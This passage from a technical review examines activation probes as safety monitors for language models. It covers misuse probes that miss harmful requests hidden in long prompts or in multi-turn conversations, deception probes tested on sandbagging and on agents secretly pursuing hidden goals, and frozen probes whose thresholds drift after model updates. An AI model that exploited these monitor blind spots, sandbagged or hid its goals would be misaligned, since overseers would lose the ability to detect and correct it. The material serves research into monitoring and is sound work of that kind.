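Misuse probes that average their scores over tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts, then hid attack requests among source code in prompts of around 900,000 tokens. If a 100-token request scores +5 per token and a million tokens of harmless code score −0.1 each, the average is about −0.0995, almost the same as the −0.1 for the code alone.

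Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token instead of the average over all tokens detects the harmful request but raises false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances for a harmless token to score high. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2, and the highest of a million about 4.9, so a threshold that suits short prompts would flag almost every long one. A compromise is to average scores over a sliding window, here ten tokens, and use the highest window average. This smooths out isolated high scores, while a request longer than the window keeps its full score.

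| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, learned weights for tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| The same probe, highest token | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
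| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the sliding window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. So for long inputs, a better pooling method can replace new training data.

Pooling did not solve multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and later turns malicious. Although the training data included such attacks, the two probes that handled long prompts best missed more than a quarter of them in testing. The only probes that caught nearly all of these attacks also flagged 70% or more of harmless conversations about security. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the 8% with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

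### Restricting the probe to fewer directions

Other repairs try to stop a probe from relying on accidental correlates by limiting the directions it can use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the three directions along which these averages varied most, and trained probes on those three coordinates alone. On five deception and five sycophancy datasets (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), this improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, mainly those where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Transfer got worse for some pairs where it had already worked well.

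When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the three coordinates for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, the resulting probe had an average AUROC of 0.639 on datasets it wasn't trained on, below the 0.732 of an ordinary probe. A simpler probe, the average activation of the deceptive characters minus that of the honest ones, did better without any training on lies. With ten added characters who deny or admit knowing something, it reached 0.916. It also beat the ordinary probe on Mistral and Gemma, but did worse on Qwen, at 0.453 against 0.559.

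Wording was again part of the reason. A probe built only from the added characters flagged 88% of the false denials of hazardous knowledge and 95% of the honest denials. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all worded "I do not know the answer." The character-based directions then scored at most 0.721, while the best random directions reached 0.733.

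They therefore built a separate knowledge direction. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denial after each:

**v** = average activation after answerable questions − average activation after unanswerable questions

A high score means the model denies knowing something it knows. On the same sentences, this direction reached 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the best random directions. It barely beat them in Qwen and failed to in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Adding the two directions did not produce a reliable detector. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on each dataset, none of the detectors in that test caught half of the lies on any model. The combination would have ranked 16th of 30 in an outside competition.

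Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and used labels from the test domains to select an average of 15 directions for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. Probes trained on role-play using only the selected directions came close to the performance of probes trained on the test domains themselves.

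This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if two kinds of deception had nothing in common, about half of the directions would shift the same way in both by chance, and test labels would find them. The next experiment avoids this objection by using no test data to choose directions. Instead, a language model read the most extreme examples for each direction and rated how general the contrast looked. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25%, respectively, of the gap to the version that used test labels.

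### When probes do well

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid guessing what a model believes, they used almost only falsehoods that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript. In about three quarters of the transcripts, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so neither the first answer nor the word "No" alone is enough to tell whether the final reply is a lie.

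At test time they ask a similar question, write each reply in turn into the transcript, and subtract:

contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a part that depends only on the transcript, such as its topic, persona or length, and a part that depends on whether the reply is true. Subtracting the score for "No" from the score for "Yes" after the same transcript removes the first part, but it can't remove an influence that changes the difference between the two scores.

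The researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a larger set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes' lead was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the incriminating steps than the Kimi K3 monitor did. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so a deployed probe would probably do somewhat worse.

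They also tested the probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five, 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms, and 63% on one that deliberately does badly at maths. That last score rose to 93% when the transcript contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of it otherwise. Comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so on these organisms the probe added little to simply asking the model.

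Part of the large gap between these results and those of Cooney and colleagues comes from comparing different measures. The fair comparison for the median AUROC of 90.8% is the AUROC of 0.75 that their probes reached, not their balanced accuracy of 0.52.

The training data probably explain more. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Size and variety may not be enough, though. When Cooney and colleagues tried the varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Al Zami and colleagues expanded their characters' questions from 30 to 150 and saw no gain. Those changes added scenarios, whereas *Telling FIBS* also breaks the link between the label and the wording, as do the mixed contexts of *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The *Telling FIBS* dataset combines both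 changes, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

The design of the probe seems to matter less. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared averaged linear probes with larger ones that read several layers and many tokens together. On most of the larger models the AUROCs differed by less than 0.05, though on Kimi K3 the larger probes reached 0.98 and the linear ones 0.89. The agent tests are also easier in one respect, because the transcript contains the incriminating action and the probe doesn't need to detect a belief that exists only in the model's weights.

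### One representation or several

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the model may have no single representation of lying, or the training contrasts may have led the probe to learn something else. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Probes trained on any one type worked on the others, but scored about 0.55 when the model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt asked for falsehoods and a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all of these cases together worked on all of them.

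Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. Joint training can't establish that by itself. Suppose factual lies and honest statements have means of +2 and −2 on one coordinate, sycophantic lies and honest statements have the same means on a different coordinate, and the noise on both has a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on factual lies has an AUROC of 0.998 on them and 0.5 on sycophantic ones. A probe trained on both adds the coordinates and reaches 0.977 on each, although the two kinds of lie share no direction.

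Their geometric result needs similar care. The similarity between two probes **w**_A and **w**_B predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) when they computed it as

**w**_Aᵀ Σ **w**_B / ( √(**w**_Aᵀ Σ **w**_A) √(**w**_Bᵀ Σ **w**_B) )

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B was trained on that domain and is nearly perfect there, so its scores nearly reproduce the labels. Agreement with B is then almost the same thing as accuracy, which makes a strong relation unsurprising under either explanation.

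Steering gives some evidence for separate representations. Steering the activations along the type-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. So a probe can read the general direction, but the model may not use it. The sycophancy datasets of Mahadik and Skapars also fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them.

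Leaving a kind of lie out of training is a better test, because a sum of unrelated signals would fail on the missing kind. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all their Llama datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset, and it rose to 0.915 without the dataset of denied knowledge. The hidden-goal results of Hollinsworth and colleagues also suggest that probes can detect lies unlike those in training, since the goals existed only in the organisms' weights and the training data contained almost nothing similar. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the training contrasts, at least for plain false statements. Evasion, omission and misleading truths may still need separate probes.

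Some disagreements are about what counts as a lie. When a model plays a flat-earther, Von Klinski and colleagues label its statements as lies because they contradict what it says as a normal assistant. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that promotes a cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. They suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not believe it has the goal of promoting the provider. By that standard the probe was right not to flag the denials to free users, but an auditor who questioned the model as a free user would have learned nothing about the goal.

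## Probes after further training of the same model

The tests in the last section mostly changed the text and kept the model fixed. In practice, developers also fine-tune the model, release new versions or compress it to save memory, and any of these can change the activations that a probe reads. A developer who keeps the old probe avoids collecting new labels, but that probe was trained on activations that the model may no longer produce.

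### What an update does to a probe's scores

Suppose an input gives the activation vector **x** before an update and **x**′ after it. A simple description of the change is

**x**′ = A**x** + **d**

where the matrix A rotates and stretches the activations and **d** shifts them all by the same amount. A frozen probe then computes

**w**·**x**′ = (Aᵀ**w**)·**x** + **w**·**d**

The shift adds the same number to every score. The rotation and stretching have the same effect as replacing the probe's weights **w** with Aᵀ**w**. An update can also add information to the activations or remove it, but the formula does not account for this.

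| Change in the activations | Frozen probe's ranking of inputs | Detection and false alarms at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the probe's direction | Same | Both rise or both fall |
| Shift at right angles to the probe's direction | Same | Same |
| Equal stretch in all directions | Same | Change |
| Rotation | Worse as the angle grows | Change |
| Stretch mainly in noisy directions | Worse | Change |
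| Information vanishes | Worse, and a refit probe fails too | Change |
| Information appears | May stay the same, though a refit probe does better | May stay the same |

### Drift in small models, and a map without labels

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that linear probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training the model, in all three random seeds. The result apparently comes from the paper's small transformers, which had 8 layers and 256 dimensions and were trained from scratch on 120,000 template-generated stories. Probes on these models decoded details of a story, such as a character's name or location, from layer 4 activations.

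The information was still there. To recover it, Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and the new version of the model and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix M plus a shift **b**, to about 7,000 pairs of activations:

min over M and **b** of Σ ‖M**x**′ + **b** − **x**‖²

The frozen probe is then applied to M**x**′ + **b** instead of **x**′. This is the same idea as aligning two people's brain activity using recordings of them watching the same film, but matched data is much easier to collect here, because a developer who still has the old version can run any amount of text through both, and the text needs no labels.

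The map restored the probes in all nine cases that Dingeto tried, but only three of them seem to involve further training of one model. The other six involve pairs of models trained separately from different random seeds, which the next section covers.

Dingeto also tested simpler maps on three of the cases, only one of which was a later version of the same model. A Procrustes rotation recovered about half of the loss. Maps that could change only one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required a map that changed 16 to 64 directions and was not a pure rotation, so training had stretched the activations as well as rotated them. The extra freedom of such a map does little harm here, unlike in fMRI, because there are thousands of noise-free pairs for 256 dimensions.

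### Fine-tuned and compressed models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested larger models, Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion), and the kinds of update that companies routinely make. Duan trained probes for four tasks on each model, froze them, and measured their AUROC after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

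| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, add-on kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, add-on merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The percentages are shares of 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and training subsample. The cases are far from independent, since probes tended to fail at the same layers and on the same tasks under every kind of fine-tuning.

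Results varied widely by task. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording in 8%. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces them. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the activations those probes read.

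As in Dingeto's small models, most of the information survived. Probes refit on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 cases. Duan then tried label-free realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 probes that had degraded enough to need it.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got above 0.70, which was a lenient criterion because most degraded probes had never fallen below 0.70. The sizes of the recoveries are better evidence. The probes for personal information had an AUROC of about 0.855 before the updates and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best label-free map restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the gain depends on matching each input with itself.

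Another approach is to train the probe on something that an update changes less. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of a few hundred stored inputs, called anchors. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model once. A rotation of the activations doesn't affect a probe that uses only these angles, because it leaves them unchanged, but a shift does change them. These probes lost less performance after model updates than ordinary probes did.

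### Cases where ranking survives

Some frozen probes work almost as well after much larger changes to the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models (models trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models trained further from that base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by its R1 model.

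In the further-trained models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training, where each test held out whole types of prompt, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

Geometry explains much of this. In the two-voxel example, a rotation of 35° lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to 94.9%, because the cosine of 35° is still 0.82. On the reasoning models, a frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% expected from their rotations. Tsatsos also found that 38 directions unrelated to safety had turned by comparable angles in the reasoning models. A measured rotation is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

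The two studies agree where they overlap, although Duan's results look much worse overall. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan used the same set for one task, and only 8% of cases degraded in that task. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

These probes may transfer more easily because they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. On the independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and they beat a classifier that sees only the prompt's text by as little as 0.03 AUROC. A prompt's wording stays the same when the model is trained further, so a probe that relies partly on wording is less affected by changes in the model.

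Probes can carry over from early to late pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. A probe trained on OLMo-3 7B at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the last checkpoint, more than a million steps later. A probe trained on Apertus-8B at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, where a newly trained probe reached 0.786.

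These probes were small transformers that read the activations of all the model's layers. A linear probe was weak from the start, at 0.58, and a probe built as a LoRA add-on to the model fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The transfer doesn't necessarily show a stable internal code, because hard questions tend to stay hard. A probe could do well on later checkpoints by recognising those questions, without detecting anything about the particular checkpoint.

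An experiment with damaged models gives this explanation some support. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one OLMo checkpoint, its average score on the questions fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the average predicted by the probe fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe was still about as good as before at ranking the questions by how likely the model was to get them right, with an AUROC of 0.76.

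### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and 15% of benign prompts trigger false alarms. The AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompts' scores also rise by 1.3, so every pair of prompts keeps its order.

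If the update instead multiplies all scores by 1.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6%, again with no change in AUROC.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold for 1% false alarms. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the next public version of the model. They studied 18 cases from 16 updates, all on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

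The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned version. AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, and the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%. The simple shift of 1.3 reproduces most of this. If the scores of harmful prompts are set so that the probe catches 40% of them before the update, the shift would raise that share to 85% and leave AUROC at 0.93.

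The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is more dangerous because it attracts less attention than many false alarms. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probe's false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value, and the share of harmful prompts it caught halved, from 74% to 37%. AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

Eight of the eleven failures were among nine cases that were mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. The other three were among nine later updates. The kind of update may explain the difference, but so may the prompts, which the researchers formatted differently for the two groups. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission from October 2026 that supports the first explanation. It found that updates to a model that has already had assistant training move the threshold less than updates to a base model.

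The training data also matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model on general instructions and, separately, on data about safe and unsafe answers. After only 25 steps, false alarms in the worst layer were 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times the target with the safety data. More steps did not make this worse. In both models, the average shift of the benign prompts was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. With the safety data, though, a small part of the shift pointed towards the probe's harmful side, and the shift was long enough for that part to matter. Each result comes from a single training run.

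To see how much of the change in false alarms comes from benign scores simply shifting or stretching, the researchers rescaled each probe's old benign scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. Across 63 cases from the nine later updates, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% when they matched only the mean. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed, matching both worked 77% of the time and matching only the mean worked 41% of the time, so the stretch is often an important part of the problem.

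### Repairing the threshold

Monitoring a probe by its AUROC misses nearly all of these changes in false-alarm rate. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had degraded. A better check is to store the benign prompts used to set the threshold, run them through the updated model, and count the false alarms. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update and layer. It flagged about 94% of those in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the combinations with such a change.

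In all nine cases of the first group, choosing a new threshold on 1,000 of the same stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the ones the monitor will see. A new threshold also can't restore the probe's ability to separate harmful from benign prompts if the update reduced it. In the Mistral-7B case with the largest rise, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

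Standardizing the activations again, as researchers do between scanning sessions, is riskier. When the researchers recomputed each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on prompts of which only 1% were harmful, as in ordinary traffic, the false alarm rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The probe's training data was balanced, so the new mean came from a very different mix of prompts, as in the scanning session in which 90% of the pictures were faces.

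Label-free realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim fitted maps from the new activations back to the old ones in 27 cases, nine of them from their own fine-tuning. The false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with a Procrustes rotation. Ridge regression's shrinkage may explain part of the difference. AUROC was high before realignment and stayed high with both maps. Duan's successful repairs were judged by AUROC, so they don't show that the repaired monitors would work at their old thresholds. A developer who realigns a probe should also reset its threshold.

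### When the information itself changes

No map can restore information that the activations no longer contain. Dingeto produced such a loss in the language model Pythia-160M. Dingeto first used extra linear outputs to train the model to keep track, at layer 6, of which of 64 common words had occurred in the recent text, then removed these outputs and continued ordinary training. Probes refit at each stage had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 at first, 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps, and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 of a model that never had the extra outputs. The model apparently had little other use for the information. Bringing the extra outputs back at every tenth step kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

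Information can also build up in a model during further training. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), researchers trained new truth probes on successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, each with a million labels. The probes' error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. The training that turned this model into an assistant lowered the error further. A frozen probe from an early checkpoint could keep its original accuracy throughout and still be much less accurate than a refit probe.

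A truth probe is harder to judge when training changes what the model believes. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents that described unusual AI behaviours, often mentioning companies or products that don't exist. It then tested whether truth probes fitted on the original models still separated statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. It fell only to 0.75 when the researchers instead trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight change to the finished assistant.

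The fine-tuned Qwen model had also started to treat fiction as real. Averaged over its four fine-tuned versions, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The probe's errors would usually be taken as a sign that it was out of date, but it may have been correctly detecting this changed belief. If so, refitting it on what is actually true would make it worse at reading the model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, although the average gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points.

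Testing the frozen probe on ordinary facts that the documents don't touch would help distinguish the two explanations. If it still works there, the model's beliefs have probably changed. If it fails there too, the activations have probably shifted so that the probe no longer fits them.

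## Moving a probe from one model to another

Dingeto's label-free map restored nine probes, six of which had been moved between small transformers trained separately from different random seeds. Such a map can therefore work between models that share no weights, at least when they share an architecture and training data. Models from different companies share neither, and if their activation vectors differ in length, a developer can't apply the old probe unchanged.

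Researchers can collect any number of noise-free pairs of activations by running the same text through both models, as they can with two versions of one model. The main studies in this section fitted their maps on 12,800 to 500,000 texts, while studies of people used hundreds of pictures or an hour or two of film.

Models are harder to match than brains in some ways. They have no equivalent of a brain atlas, so researchers can't know in advance which layer of a 32-layer model corresponds to which layer of a 48-layer one. Models also often have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so their tokens don't pair up. Researchers get around the token mismatch by comparing activations at the last token of a text, by taking each unit's highest activation over the whole text, or by using only models with the same tokenizer.

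Developers often do not need to move a probe. If the label describes the text, such as whether a review is positive, they can run the labelled texts through the new model and fit a new probe to its activations. Moving a probe is most useful when the label describes the first model's own state, such as whether it was lying, because the new model may not be in that state when it processes the same text.

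### One rule for probes and another for steering

Suppose researchers run the same neutral texts through models A and B and fit a linear map from B's activations to A's:

**x**_A ≈ M**x**_B + **b**

Substituting this into the score of A's probe gives

**w**_A·**x**_A ≈ **w**_A·(M**x**_B + **b**) = (Mᵀ**w**_A)·**x**_B + **w**_A·**b**

A's probe therefore becomes the vector Mᵀ**w**_A in B, with one weight for each of B's units. The last term affects only the threshold.

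Steering means adding a vector **δ** to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This vector is a displacement, so it needs a map N in the opposite direction, from A to B:

**x**_B ≈ N**x**_A + **c**

If A's activations move from **x**_A to **x**_A + **δ**, the prediction for B moves by N**δ**. The constant **c** cancels.

Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the second coordinate is ten times as large. Then N multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and M divides it by 10. In A, texts with some concept average (1, 1) and texts without it average (−1, −1). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear probe for A has weights (16, 1) and is right 98% of the time. The probe rule turns these weights into (16, 0.1), which give the same scores in B as the original weights give in A, so accuracy stays at 98%. The steering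 rule turns the original weights into (16, 10). The noisy second coordinate then dominates the score, and accuracy falls to 72%.

The opposite mistake, converting a steering vector with the probe rule, makes steering fail. The displacement in A from the average text without the concept to the average text with it is (2, 2), which corresponds to (2, 20) in B. The probe rule would give (2, 0.2), which moves the second coordinate by only a hundredth of the required distance.

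The rules give the same vector when N = Mᵀ. If the two maps also undo each other, N is the inverse of M, so the inverse of M must equal its transpose, which is true only of a rotation. If M rotates and also stretches every direction equally, the two rules give vectors that differ only in length, which is harmless.

### Truthfulness and sentiment across three model families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both rules on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. For each pair of models, they fitted a ridge regression from each model to the other, using 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. They then moved directions for truthfulness, based on true and false answers to quiz-like questions, and for sentiment, based on restaurant and shop reviews.

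They first asked whether the best probe within a model is also the best steering direction. Let Δμ be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and let Σ be the covariance of activations within each class. They compared the directions

**w** ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

for many values of λ. A large λ gives Δμ itself, and a smaller one puts less weight on directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. The best probes had a λ close to the average variance per unit and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much nearer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction that made the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, when both disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. Sadeghi and Becker therefore moved the best probe direction for detection and Δμ for steering.

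The table gives the moved direction's performance as a share of that of the target model's own direction. For probes, performance here means AUROC minus 0.5.

| Direction moved | Target model | Correct rule | Other rule | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | LLaMA or Qwen | 81% to 91% | 62% to 87% | 80% to 95% |
| Probe | Gemma | 86% to 91% | −10% to 17% | 57% to 90% |
| Steering | LLaMA or Qwen | 54% to 93% | −13% to 85% | not tested |
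| Steering | Gemma | 44% to 72% | 21% to 32% | not tested |

Probes moved by the wrong rule failed completely in Gemma. Gemma's own Δμ barely separates the classes, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, so its activations probably vary a lot in directions unrelated to either concept. The steering rule would carry that variation into the probe, as in the stretched-coordinate example.

Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set before the experiment. They counted a role (probing or steering) as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of its effect and as weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. Of the other three combinations, one showed sharing for probes only and two showed it for both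 roles. The 12 combinations also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC changes little with separation near its maximum, so it understates how much the probes lose. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of the separation between its two classes still has an AUROC of about 0.90, which is 84% of its original margin above chance. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and by that measure they beat steering in nine combinations instead of 11.

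The maps may cause part of the steering loss. They predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A poor map probably hurts steering more than probing, because a probe needs only one weighted sum of the activations to be accurate, while a steering vector must be accurate in every direction that affects the model's behaviour.

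### Losses in two other studies

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes and steering vectors between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Stitching means running the first layers of one model, mapping the activations into a second model, and running the second model's remaining layers on the result. The researchers trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other.

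How well stitching worked depended on the models. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a next-token prediction error 11% higher than GPT-2 medium's own. Stitching the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 into the 9-billion-parameter version raised the error by 39%, while stitching the larger into the smaller raised it by 8%.

One experiment used two tiny Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, and eight yes/no classification tasks. Averaged over the tasks, a probe trained on the smaller model and applied to the larger model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. A second kind of probe, which used only a few selected features, transferred poorly on tasks about code and language identification. Refitting it on the same features restored its accuracy, so the mapping had preserved the information.

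The steering test was to make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. Averaged over 20 languages, the 2-billion-parameter model's own vectors produced the intended language in 54% of replies, and vectors moved from the larger model produced it in 29%. The gap varied widely by language. The moved vector produced German in 79% of replies, and the model's own vector did so in 81%. For Hungarian the figures were 6% and 72%, and for Latvian 0% and 50%.

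Vectors for languages that were common in the web text Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps transferred better than vectors for rare ones. Poor coverage in that text may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. The moved vector for Greek produced Greek in 48% of the smaller model's replies but in only 4% of the larger model's, although both maps were fitted on the same text and each model's own Greek vector worked more than 80% of the time.

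In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), Puri, Berend and colleagues aimed to move thousands of labelled directions at once. They started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a network that describes the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of about 16,000, most of which have a plain-language description. They then used 500,000 texts to fit a Procrustes map from this "atlas" to other models, including GPT-2, several Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B.

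To check the result, they moved 100 randomly chosen features to each model and ranked 500,000 new texts by the moved direction. If the move worked, texts that activated the feature in Gemma should rank high. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86. The average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked texts are correct, was 0.36 to 0.49, where chance was 0.046, so many of the top-ranked texts were wrong. The study didn't compare the moved features with probes trained directly on the new models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in the move.

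Ordinary linear regression did worse than the rotation, with an average precision of 0.13 to 0.23. One possible cause is the transfer rule. Puri and colleagues carried every direction forward from the atlas to the new model, even when they used it to rank texts. This makes no difference for a rotation, but for a regression the forward map is correct for steering and not for probes. The transfer rule can't explain everything, since regression also did badly at steering.

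Vectors moved from another model steered Llama 3.1 less effectively than its own vectors. The researchers tested both on ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, with a score of 100 meaning that every generated text expressed the concept. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own vectors scored 37.8 and the moved ones 32.2. Llama's own vectors came from fewer than 200 artificial sentences per concept, so better ones might have widened the gap.

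### Do models converge on one geometry?

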